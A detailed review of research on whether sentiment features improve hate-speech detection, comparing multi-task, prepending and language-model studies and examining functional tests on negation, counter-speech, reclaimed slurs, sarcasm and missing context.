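In multi-task learning, one network learns to detect hate and classify sentiment at the same time. The two tasks share an encoder, and each has its own small output layer, called a head. Training alternates between batches of posts labelled for hate and batches labelled for sentiment. Each batch adjusts its task's head and the shared encoder, so the encoder has to represent text in a way that suits both tasks. The two sets of labels can come from different posts, so researchers can use existing large sentiment collections. The finished detector doesn't need a separate sentiment tool, because whatever it learned about sentiment is in the encoder.

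In the third method, prepending, a sentiment model labels every post in the collection "negative", "neutral" or "positive", and the researcher adds that word to the start of the post. The detector trains on the resulting text, so its encoder processes the label in context, like any other word.

Appending or prepending a sentiment tool's output passes the tool's mistakes on to the detector, as the example about voting shows. Multi-task learning can teach the encoder unhelpful features if the sentiment data differs too much from the posts the detector has to classify.

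### Correlation and added value

Negative sentiment can correlate with hate and still add nothing to a detector that already uses the words in a post. Suppose a collection has 100 abusive and 100 harmless posts, and a detector flags every post that contains an insult.

| | Negative sentiment | Other sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, contains an insult | 80 | 0 |
| Abusive, no insult | 10 | 10 |
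| Harmless, contains an insult | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless, no insult | 45 | 45 |

Of the 100 abusive posts, 90 are negative, compared with 55 of the 100 harmless ones. The correlation between negativity and abuse is 0.39, about as strong as the one Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury measured on Wikipedia comments. But all the posts with insults are negative, so sentiment cannot help the detector separate the abusive ones from the harmless ones. Among the posts without insults, 10 of the 55 negative posts and 10 of the 55 others are abusive. Sentiment therefore adds no information to a detector that already identifies insults.

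This is to be expected, because a sentiment tool computes its score from the words of the post. The score holds no information that the words lack, that is, P(hate | words, sentiment) = P(hate | words). Sentiment can therefore help only a detector that makes imperfect use of the words, as every detector does. For example, a sentiment word list may include weights for rare words that never appeared in the detector's training data. Sentiment may also help when users disguise the insults that the detector has learned, which is where Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's neural network gained most from it.

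Language models leave less room for gains from added sentiment features because they already learn much about sentiment from ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a model with only half a billion parameters correctly classified 90% of 600 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Removing emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotions, lowered accuracy by only 0.66 points more than removing random directions did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The model's ability to judge sentiment therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few emotion components that a researcher could usefully strengthen. However, film reviews are easier to classify than abusive tweets because reviewers usually state their opinions openly.

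### Training on sentiment, emotion and target together

Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech*, tested multi-task learning with the language model BERT as the shared encoder. They reasoned that abuse usually expresses a negative opinion, that its author often feels or feigns anger, and that it has a target. Their network had four heads, one each for abuse, sentiment, emotion and the target of the offence (an individual, a group, something else or nobody). All four tasks had equal weight in training.

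The abuse labels came from HASOC, a recurring competition whose datasets have one class for hateful, offensive and profane tweets and another for all other tweets. The team used the 2019 data to choose between designs and the 2021 data for the final test.

| Tasks trained together | 2019 macro-F1 | 2019 recall, abusive tweets | 2021 development macro-F1 | 2021 test macro-F1 | 2021 test recall, abusive tweets |
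|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse only | 0.777 | 0.674 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.886 |
| Abuse and sentiment | 0.780 | 0.708 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.891 |
| Abuse and emotion | 0.787 | 0.642 | 0.807 | 0.771 | 0.892 |
| Abuse and target | 0.788 | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.892 |
| All four | 0.799 | 0.733 | 0.809 | 0.795 | 0.917 |

Adding sentiment alone raised macro-F1 by 0.003 on the 2019 tweets and 0.002 on the 2021 test tweets. On the 2019 data, the main effect was that the detector flagged more tweets. Judging by the precision and recall figures, for every 100 abusive tweets it caught about three more and wrongly flagged about four more harmless ones. On the 2021 test set of 1,281 tweets, it classified about three more correctly, judging by the figures.

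The four tasks together did better. On the 2019 data, the combined detector caught about six more of every 100 abusive tweets and wrongly flagged only about one more harmless tweet. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the emotion data using the same test tweets. They tried six emotion collections, and macro-F1 ranged from 0.771 to 0.787 depending on the collection, compared with 0.777 for BERT without any extra task.

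The 2021 test is fairer, and the gain there was smaller. The combined detector caught about 25 more abusive tweets and wrongly flagged about 14 more harmless ones. That is a good trade-off in this test set, where, judging by the scores, about 62% of the tweets were abusive. If only 10% were abusive, a detector with the same error rates would catch about three more abusive tweets in every 1,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 26 more harmless ones.

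Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues noted that emotion and target helped in 2019 but hurt in the 2021 test, and they suggest that the data or its annotation had changed. But even within the 2021 data, emotion and target raised the score on the development tweets and lowered it on the test tweets. Chance is a simpler explanation. About 81% of 1,281 tweets were classified correctly, and the standard error of that percentage is about 1.1 points, more than twice the largest gain in macro-F1 on the test set. The detectors were tested on the same tweets, so the error in the difference between them is smaller, but the team reported no significance tests. They also trained each detector with its own learning rate and number of passes through the data, which could account for a few tenths of a point.

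Their examples show how the extra tasks might help. BERT missed "I don't think I have ever disliked anyone more than I dislike you." The combined detector caught it, and its other heads labelled the tweet as negative, sad and aimed at an individual. BERT also wrongly flagged a joke about a father's reaction to average exam marks, which the combined detector did not flag and labelled as positive. These cases are only suggestive, because the four heads produce their outputs in parallel, so a correct sentiment label next to a correct abuse label doesn't show that one led to the other.

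Another corrected case was a tweet defending a man's refusal to be served by Muslims. The dataset labels it harmless, so classifying it that way counted as an improvement. Rossini would probably call the tweet intolerant but civil.

It is also unclear which sentiment data the paper used. Its text describes the 4,870 tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for stance and sentiment, but its table of datasets lists 63,192 tweets. If the smaller figure is right, the detector learned sentiment from tweets on a few controversial topics, and a larger, more varied collection might have helped more.

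### A sentiment dataset that was probably about hate

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported much larger gains in *Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*. They argued that derogatory words are the most direct clue to hate, but that a detector relying on them makes predictable mistakes. One of their examples compares Jews to pigs without using any obviously negative word, and another uses a swear word to express excitement. They hoped a detector would learn to handle such cases from the large amount of data labelled for sentiment.

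The network converts each word into 300 numbers that represent its meaning, then adds 100 more that depend on whether the tweet contains a term from a dictionary of derogatory words. Several identical processing units each produce a summary of the tweet. Each task has a gate that gives the units weights adding up to 1, and the task's head receives the weighted average of the summaries. Some units can therefore serve both the hate task and the sentiment task, while others serve mainly one.

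They tested the network on the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, counting offensive tweets as not hateful, and on 11,971 tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women. They then removed parts of the network to see what each contributed.

| Version | Davidson tweets, accuracy | Davidson tweets, weighted F1 | Immigrants and women, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
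| No dictionary, no sentiment data | 94.0 | 94.0 | 59.3 |
| Dictionary only | 94.5 | 94.3 | 61.3 |
| Dictionary and sentiment data | 95.1 | 96.3 | 65.2 |

The sentiment data raised F1 by 2.0 and 3.9 points, far more than in any of the experiments with BERT. The Davidson accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 1,430 of the 24,783 tweets are hateful, so a program that labelled nothing as hate would be right 94.2% of the time.

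A larger problem is that the "sentiment" data was probably hate-speech data. Zhou and colleagues describe it as 31,962 tweets, 2,242 negative and 29,720 positive, from a copy of a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest's organiser, the data-science training site Analytics Vidhya, explained in its *Comprehensive Hands on Guide to Twitter Sentiment Analysis with dataset and code* (2018) that a tweet is labelled 1 if it is racist or sexist and 0 if it is not. The name matches, and TensorFlow's *tweets_hate_speech_detection* dataset, which uses the same definition, also has 31,962 training tweets.

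The proportions also fit this explanation, since 93% of ordinary tweets are much more likely to be free of racism and sexism than to be positive. Under those labels, a furious complaint about a late train counts as "positive". The experiment therefore probably shows that training on a second collection of hate speech helps a detector find hate speech, which is useful but provides little evidence about sentiment. The same mislabelling could affect other studies that use this dataset, because its title in the contest was "Twitter Sentiment Analysis".

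### Adding sentiment to a finished language model

In *Leveraging Sentiment for Offensive Text Classification*, Islam (2024) tested prepending sentiment labels to the text in OLID, a collection of 14,100 English tweets, about a third of them offensive. He labelled every tweet with a ready-made sentiment model, so an entry might begin "negative @USER The Liberals are mentally unstable!!" He then trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the tweets with and without these labels.

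Adding sentiment labels raised the detector's macro-F1 from 82.28 to 82.56 and its average precision from 82.94 to 83.70, but lowered its average recall from 81.71 to 81.52. The detector with labels flagged fewer tweets as offensive, so it wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets but also missed more offensive ones, which would not help a moderation team that wants to find abuse.

The result also comes from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. A different seed can easily change a score by more than 0.28 points. In the same experiment, replacing DeBERTa with its newer version, DeBERTa v3, lowered macro-F1 by 1.06 points, almost four times the effect of the sentiment labels.

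The sentiment labels look useful on their own, because the sentiment model rated no offensive tweet as positive and rated offensive tweets negative more often than inoffensive ones. But it rated most tweets neutral, and the neutral label did not help the detector. The negative label helped the detector recognise inoffensive tweets, the opposite of what one would expect if the detector treated negativity as a sign of offence. The label may have helped it distinguish complaints from insults, but with one training run the result could also be chance.

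Bauwelinck and Lefever (2019) combined sentiment features with linguistic features and Twitter-specific features, such as hashtags and profanity. According to *To BAN or Not to BAN* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020), the Twitter features were the most useful, and adding sentiment did not improve the predictions. Miok and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found emotion features helpful, but those studies used older kinds of classifier.

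Miok and colleagues ran a test with BERT on 1,430 hateful tweets from the Davidson collection and about 3,600 others. They ran each tweet through the model 1,000 times, randomly switching off a tenth of the network's connections each time, and collected the 1,000 probabilities of hate. They then added emotion scores from SenticNet, a database that links words and concepts to feelings such as anger, disgust and joy. A second classifier used the probabilities and emotion scores to make the final decision.

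Adding the emotion scores left accuracy at 91.4% and raised F1 from 90.4 to 90.5, but F1 typically varied by nearly a point across the five test portions of the data. The emotion scores of hateful and "other" tweets had similar distributions, as one would expect when most of the "other" tweets are offensive.

This design made it hard for emotion scores to improve detection, because BERT had already reduced each tweet to probabilities before the system added them. The second classifier could not learn, for example, that anger matters more when a tweet mentions an ethnic group. Miok and colleagues suggest building emotion into the model instead. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did this a year later with multi-task learning, and emotion raised their score on two sets of tweets and lowered it on the third.

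### HierSentNet and its revision

*Hierarchical Sentiment Analysis Framework for Hate Speech Detection* (Naznin, Rahman and Alve, 2024) proposed a system that a later version of the paper calls HierSentNet. The two versions reach opposite conclusions about sentiment.

The system first merges all the smaller classes and trains a model to separate them from the largest class. A second model then sorts the merged posts into their original classes. Both models attach sentiment features to the encoder's summary of the post. The 2024 version used two pretrained encoders, RoBERTa and its multilingual version, XLM-RoBERTa. It concluded that sentiment analysis and a trained transformer (the type of network used in BERT and RoBERTa) "considerably" improve detection.

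Its results do not support that claim about sentiment. The tables compare RoBERTa with XLM-RoBERTa, which scored slightly higher, but they include no version of either detector without sentiment. They also give a different accuracy for each class of a yes-or-no task (87% and 73% for RoBERTa), although such a task has only one accuracy.

The later version tests each part of the system separately. Naznin and colleagues trained 24 configurations on five random splits of the Davidson tweets and on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three annotators labelled each HateXplain post. Most of the detectors were linear models, which add up weighted counts of words and word fragments. Some configurations added VADER's scores to these counts.

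On the Davidson tweets, adding sentiment changed macro-F1 by at most 0.6 points. With class weighting, which makes mistakes on the rare hateful tweets count for more during training, the effect was not statistically significant. The effect was small because hateful and offensive tweets are almost equally negative, so a polarity score can't separate them. Scores for individual emotions, taken from word lists, did no better.

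Wei and colleagues found a clearer gap between hateful and offensive tweets in the same dataset when they used TextBlob, which on average rated the hateful ones negative and the offensive ones neutral. The difference in tools probably explains this, because VADER gives strongly negative weights to many common swear words, and the offensive tweets contain many of them.

The two-step design lowered macro-F1 by 0.8 to 1.5 points. On the Davidson tweets the largest class is "offensive", so the first model must separate offensive tweets from a mixture of hateful and harmless ones, and the second model never sees an offensive tweet in training. Class weighting helped far more than either of the system's two main ideas, raising F1 for hate by 8.6 to 9.1 points in models without the two steps. It also distorts the probabilities a detector outputs, but dividing the raw scores by a single fitted number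 largely corrected this, reducing the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy from 5.4% to 1.9% on the Davidson tweets and from 15.0% to 3.0% on HateXplain.

Sentiment did help on OLID, the tweet collection that Islam used. Its annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive, then whether it had a target, and then whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. Adding sentiment raised the score by 2.8 points for sorting tweets into the five resulting classes and by 2.5 points for separating offensive tweets from inoffensive ones. Insults and swearing are more negative than ordinary conversation, so polarity helps with the second task.

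Further tests in the revised paper show how much a sentiment score would have to repair:

- Detectors lost 21 to 31 points of macro-F1 when trained on one of the two main datasets and tested on the other.
- One detector flagged tweets containing a reclaimed slur, a term common in African-American English, at more than twice the base rate.
- On HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences, the detectors caught at most 31% of the hateful ones. Sentiment changed overall accuracy by −0.1 points. An adjustment that raised the share caught by the Davidson-trained detector to 42% also cut its accuracy on harmless sentences from 75.5% to 65.5%, so it mainly made the detector quicker to flag.
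- On HateXplain, detectors missed hate against women, homosexual people and refugees far more often than hate against Jewish or African people.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how much any added feature could improve a detector, because some posts have no label that all the annotators agreed on. One of the simpler detectors reached a macro-F1 of 75.6 on the 974 HateXplain test posts where all three annotators agreed, and 55.3 on the 950 where one dissented. Of its 628 errors, 68% were on posts with a dissenting annotator.

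The revised paper reports the most careful of these experiments, but it leaves out an important case, pretrained transformers, which were the subject of the 2024 version and which it says may use sentiment differently. It also did not test multi-task learning. With five Davidson splits, the significance tests had little power to detect differences below about one point, so they could have missed a small real benefit.

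### Why the results differ

The reported changes look less contradictory given each detector's classification task and starting model. This table omits the work of Zhou and colleagues because their extra data was probably not about sentiment.

| Experiment | Decision | Model without sentiment | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naznin and colleagues (revised), OLID | Offensive or not | Word-based classifier | +2.5 |
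| Islam, OLID | Offensive or not | DeBERTa | +0.3 |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, HASOC 2019 and 2021 | Hateful, offensive or profane, or none of these | BERT | +0.3 and +0.2 |
| Naznin and colleagues (revised), Davidson tweets | Hateful, offensive or neither | Word-based classifier | 0.6 at most |
| Miok and colleagues, Davidson tweets | Hateful or not | BERT | +0.1 (emotion scores) |

Sentiment separates rude posts from polite ones better than it separates hate from other rudeness. Adding it improved a word-based classifier by 2.5 points when the task was to find offensive language, but by almost nothing when the classifier also had to distinguish hate from other offensive language. The second result is the relevant one for a platform that wants to find attacks on groups.

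The gain from adding sentiment also depends on the strength of the starting model. In the two OLID experiments, it was 2.5 points with a word-based classifier and 0.3 with DeBERTa. The experiments added sentiment in different ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop is what one would expect if DeBERTa had already learned most of what the sentiment label contains. Choosing a better model can also improve detection about as much as adding sentiment did at best. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared 38 models on a combined collection of about 48,000 posts. RoBERTa classified 91.5% of them correctly, against 88.6% for the best traditional classifier.

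None of the changes on pretrained models is large enough to establish a benefit from a single training run. Herrmann and colleagues' repeated runs on memes varied by far more than the three points they were trying to measure, although they had much less training data. A convincing test would train a detector with and without sentiment, using the same settings and many random seeds, and report whether the gain persists. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' combined detector would be a good candidate because it is the only one on a pretrained model that gained two points on any test set.

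### Newer language models

Detectors now often start from language models larger than BERT, so adding a sentiment score should help even less. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) found that small general-purpose language models, once trained on labelled hate speech, matched or slightly exceeded DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Such models did substantially better with a few examples in their instructions than with none.

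Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, tested a related kind of added feature on six models, ranging from a word-based classifier to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. They extended each model's representation of a post with the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other kinds of word in it, along with its use of profanity and capital letters. Like sentiment scores, these features summarise the text in a few numbers. Profanity and capitals also overlap with what VADER measures.

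They ran the models on four collections: tweets from American extremist groups, posts from Gab and Reddit, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and a merged set. Some configurations only rebalanced the training data to make hateful posts less rare, while others also added the features, so comparing the two isolates the features' effect. Adding the features raised macro-F1 in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged in 2. The largest rise was 3.2 points, for DistilBERT on Stormfront, and the largest fall was 12.9 points, for gpt-oss-20b on the merged set.

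Useless features and random variation would produce a pattern like this, except for the large fall, which suggests that adding numerical features to a large model can disrupt its training. The experiment did not include polarity, so it is only indirect evidence about sentiment, and a well-chosen sentiment score might work better.

Detectors need the most help with the extremist tweets, because many of these tweets express hate implicitly. Without rebalancing, no model reached a macro-F1 of 0.50 on them. Rebalancing raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 0.483 to 0.566, and the added features raised it only to 0.571.

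## Test sentences with negation, quotation, swearing, sarcasm and missing context

An overall score shows how often a detector is wrong but reveals little about which posts it gets wrong. Researchers study this with functional tests, which are sets of short sentences in which one feature changes while the rest stays the same. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A good detector flags only the first, but VADER gives both the same score.

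### HateCheck and its successors

The best-known set of functional tests is HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil-society groups, then chose 29 features to test with 3,728 English sentences. Some features are ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, swearing and misspellings. Others are harmless but resemble hate, such as counter-speech, insults aimed at objects, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed for its own use. Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap that the team filled with each of seven groups in turn: immigrants, Muslims, women, disabled people, Black people, gay people and trans people.

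Among the detectors of 2021, versions of BERT trained on hate speech made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of the other groups, according to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). Detectors also tended to wrongly flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

Language models now do much better overall. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four models sold for large-scale labelling: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed) was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

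Two of the models still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. Wang and Song compared each model's errors on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of which are hateful. Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful sentences about women, including "I really can't stand women like you," and about 1% of those about the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points.

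Wang and Song also collected the models' reasons for their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it explained the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it was about a group, but it referred to protected status when the same sentence was about another group. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the gap in errors doesn't depend on them. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hate against them after it was added.

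A sentiment score would not have this bias, since "can't stand" is equally negative whether it refers to women, Muslims or Mondays.

Other teams have built versions of HateCheck for more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues translated 655 templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, filled them with groups that local experts chose, and kept only the sentences on which three native speakers agreed. The table gives F1 scores for models without further training.

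| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini (Google) | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |

The models did best on threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on counter-speech that quotes or mentions hate, and they also struggled with negated hateful statements. The harmless sentences in these two harder groups contain the same hostile words as hateful ones.

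Training the open models on labelled social media posts raised most scores but lowered others. Gemma gained 5.8 points in Thai but lost 12.0 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues tested Mandarin with an earlier set of sentences written for Singapore. The training narrowed some of the gaps between features without closing them.

### Negation

Negation can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving a hostile word in place. VADER reasonably scores "I don't hate immigrants" at +0.46, but it scores "I don't know anyone who would hate immigrants" at −0.57, the same as "I hate immigrants", because "don't" is outside the three words it checks before "hate". Checking more words causes other errors, as Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's results showed.

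A trained detector can make the same mistake for a different reason. If most training posts that contain a hostile phrase are hateful, the detector learns to treat the phrase itself as strong evidence of hate. To classify negated uses correctly, it must also learn which words a negation applies to, and the training data may contain few examples of negation.

Negation can also turn pleasant words into an attack, as in the invented sentence "Muslims don't deserve kindness." A sentiment tool will rate this sentence as negative if it handles the negation correctly and as positive if it misses the negation. Ng and colleagues single out harmless negation as a persistent weakness, which suggests that language models recognise hateful negation more reliably.

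### Counter-speech that quotes hate

People who oppose a hateful statement often repeat it. "My neighbour painted over a sign reading 'I hate immigrants'" scores −0.57 on VADER, the same as the words on the sign alone. Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A detector has to recognise that the writer is only mentioning the hateful words, which is harder online because people often leave out the quotation marks.

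Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often detectors confuse mentioning hateful language with using it. They used hateful statements, each paired with a reply that experts had written to counter it. One statement called feminism "a divisive force in society", and the reply repeated the phrase while arguing that only people who have read nothing but feminism's critics believe it. Across the pairs on hate and misinformation, the longest run of words shared by statement and reply averaged about three and a half words.

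| Detector | Counter-speech wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Perspective's insult score, which is the closest to a measure of tone, rarely flagged counter-speech, but it missed most of the hate because many hateful statements contain no insult. The margins of error are 4 to 10 points, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. The gap in overall errors between either model and Perspective's toxicity score is larger.

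Models seem to make some of these errors because they confuse using words with mentioning them. Gligorić and colleagues asked the models separately whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 flagged 16% of the counter-speech as harmful when it got this question wrong and 5% when it got it right, with hate speech and misinformation combined. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

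Newer work has found the same kind of error in detectors that check text written by language models. *DART* (2026) examined a retrained model's answers, focusing on those whose hate scores had risen most. A hate detector flagged 68% of these, compared with 28% before the retraining, although a separate toxicity score had fallen. After a second model rewrote the answers, the share was still 46%. The paper argues that the remaining flags are hard to avoid because an answer often has to name a group or repeat a harmful claim to refute it.

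Counter-speech can itself be rude. Levi, Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues of Dissent*, labelled 720 tweets from 92 conversations containing hate against Jews and replies opposing it. Of the 175 counter-speech tweets, 61% appealed to emotion and 39% attacked the credibility of the other side. Of the 123 hateful tweets, 82% appealed to emotion and 2% attacked anyone's credibility. One counter-speech reply read "What you are is a weirdo who has been reported for racism." Any accurate sentiment tool would rate that as negative, so better handling of quotation would not help.

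### Swearing and insults that attack no group

People swear to be friendly, to complain or to emphasise a point, as in the invented sentence "That was a damn beautiful goal." Swear words lower the score in most sentiment lists and are common in abusive training posts, so both kinds of tool tend to treat them as a warning sign.

The best measurements of this problem come from real posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 20,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones across languages and countries. The team ranked the tweets by the score of the best available hate detector. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive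 but not hateful. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even at the top of the ranking. The "offensive" class includes insults and threats as well as swearing, so friendly swearing alone must account for a smaller share.

Current language models make a related error. Wang and Song found that all four of their models failed on the same HateCheck sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Most of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models labelled as hate more readily than HateCheck does. HateCheck requires an attack on someone for belonging to a protected group, so it doesn't count "You are an idiot" as hate speech. Some of these errors therefore come from a difference in definition, and a platform that bans personal insults might prefer the models' answers. A researcher using the models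 to count hate speech would overcount it.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur can express affection or pride when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. Its entry in a sentiment list is the same no matter who uses the word, and a short post may not show who wrote it.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts. The systems were four general language models, including GPT-4o, four models built for moderation, and Perspective. The sample had 100 posts for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and in about 59% of posts the majority considered the slur reclaimed.

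None of the systems agreed well with the communities, and Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was best for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, kappa was below zero for nearly every system, and the highest value was 0.04. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every post in which the slur was reclaimed. Calling every slur reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions.

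The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which removes much of the difficulty, but the basic instructions to the models didn't include this context. WildGuard was designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than tweets, and Chance and Chang counted any flag from it as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. However, moderation systems also lack this information about the author.

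More detailed instructions helped some models and hurt others. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its F1 for finding reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For Llama 3 and WildChat, the extra definitions introduced more errors than they corrected.

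Reclaimed slurs also explain an apparent bias in HateCheck results, where detectors seem to flag harmless sentences about some groups more than others. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some of its seven groups, and those sentences produce many of the false positives. Wang and Song found that most of the difference between groups disappears when they compare identical sentences.

### Sarcasm and abuse in pleasant words

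Sarcastic writers usually use a positive word to mean the opposite. VADER scores "Great, more immigrants" at +0.62 because "great" is the only one of these words in its lexicon. Sarcasm is also hard to include in a functional test, because each test sentence has to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless to a reader who knows nothing about its author. HateCheck has no category for sarcasm.

Language models can recognise some sarcasm if their instructions mention it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tested several open models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, and found that explicit instructions to check for sarcasm and criticism were important for good performance in every model. Telling the models to check whether a post promotes antisemitism also helped, a check that separates posts expressing antisemitism from posts reporting it. These results concern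 instructions for one kind of hate and don't show how often the models understood sarcastic posts.

Some researchers avoid the problem by labelling sarcasm and sentiment separately. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) does this for Icelandic blog comments, with one question about whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral and another about whether it is sarcastic. A detector trained on both labels could learn to distinguish sarcastic positive comments from sincere ones, which have the same polarity label.

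Abuse can also use pleasant or neutral words without any sarcasm. In the invented sentence "I'm sure she would be happier with her own people", a word list would probably match only positive words. The reader has to infer that the writer wants the woman to leave. This is implicit abuse, and benevolent sexism is one form of it. Spotting it requires knowing what people usually mean by such remarks.

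Ng and colleagues found that their models performed unevenly on implicit insults, especially in languages where the meaning depends on local idioms. In Gligorić and colleagues' test, GPT-4 missed a fifth of the hateful statements, many of which are phrased as opinions. Hy4 classified "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on immigration policy, although HateCheck counts it as hateful. Many readers would also find this sentence hard to classify because it resembles an ordinary policy argument. *SoftHateBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for hostility that stays within the wording of a platform's rules.

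### Missing conversation

A post can be harmless alone and hateful as a reply, or the reverse. "They should all go home" is considerate when said about staff during a snowstorm and hostile as a comment on a news story about refugees. A sentiment classifier that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases.

Tonneau and colleagues examined tweets that annotators had labelled neutral but detectors had given the highest hate scores. A substantial share were replies that might have been hateful, but annotators could not tell without seeing the original tweet. One said that illegal migrants "say it themselves", without indicating what they say. Some of the detectors' false positives may therefore be real hate that the labels missed.

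Under Levi and colleagues' rules, the annotator read each conversation from the first tweet to the end of each branch. The annotator judged hate from the tweet itself but could use the rest of the conversation to identify counter-speech, because a reply such as "this was debunked years ago" opposes hate only if the earlier tweet was hateful. The results come from one annotator and from conversations chosen because they contained both hate and replies to it, so they don't show how common such replies are elsewhere.

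Friðriksdóttir and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each comment to label along with the start of the blog post and the earlier comments. Their human annotators could open the same material. This makes the labels more realistic, but measuring how many judgements the context changed would require labelling the same comments with and without it, and recording whether each annotator had read the thread.

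### The reader's background

Readers may also judge the same post differently because of their own experience. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of English comments about people of colour, comparing white annotators with annotators of colour. They represented the meanings of each comment's words as a list of numbers, then fitted a statistical model to predict the hate rating from those numbers, allowing the link between meaning and rating to differ between the two groups.

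Both groups largely shared one scale. Slurs, calls to eliminate people and comparisons with vermin were at the hateful end, while counter-speech, thoughtful discussion of race and praise for the achievements of people of colour were at the other. Differences between the groups accounted for only 1.9% of the variation that the shared scale and the groups' average ratings left unexplained, or less than 1% of all variation in ratings.

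The small difference has a plausible pattern. White annotators' ratings responded more to openly violent words, and those of annotators of colour responded more to comments whose meaning depends on context, such as emotional remarks about race. If that is right, labels from mostly white annotators would track negative wording slightly more closely than labels from a mixed group. But when Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with a different set of word meanings, the groups still differed, but on different kinds of words. They also treated several ratings of the same comment as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study is good evidence that annotators' backgrounds matter a little, but only weak evidence about which comments they affect.

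### How common each case is

Functional tests show that a detector makes a certain kind of error, but their designers choose how many sentences each category contains. The number of reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, for example, doesn't reflect how often people use them. HateCheck also has less variety than its size suggests, because 2,947 of its 3,728 sentences come from 421 templates, each repeated for seven groups.

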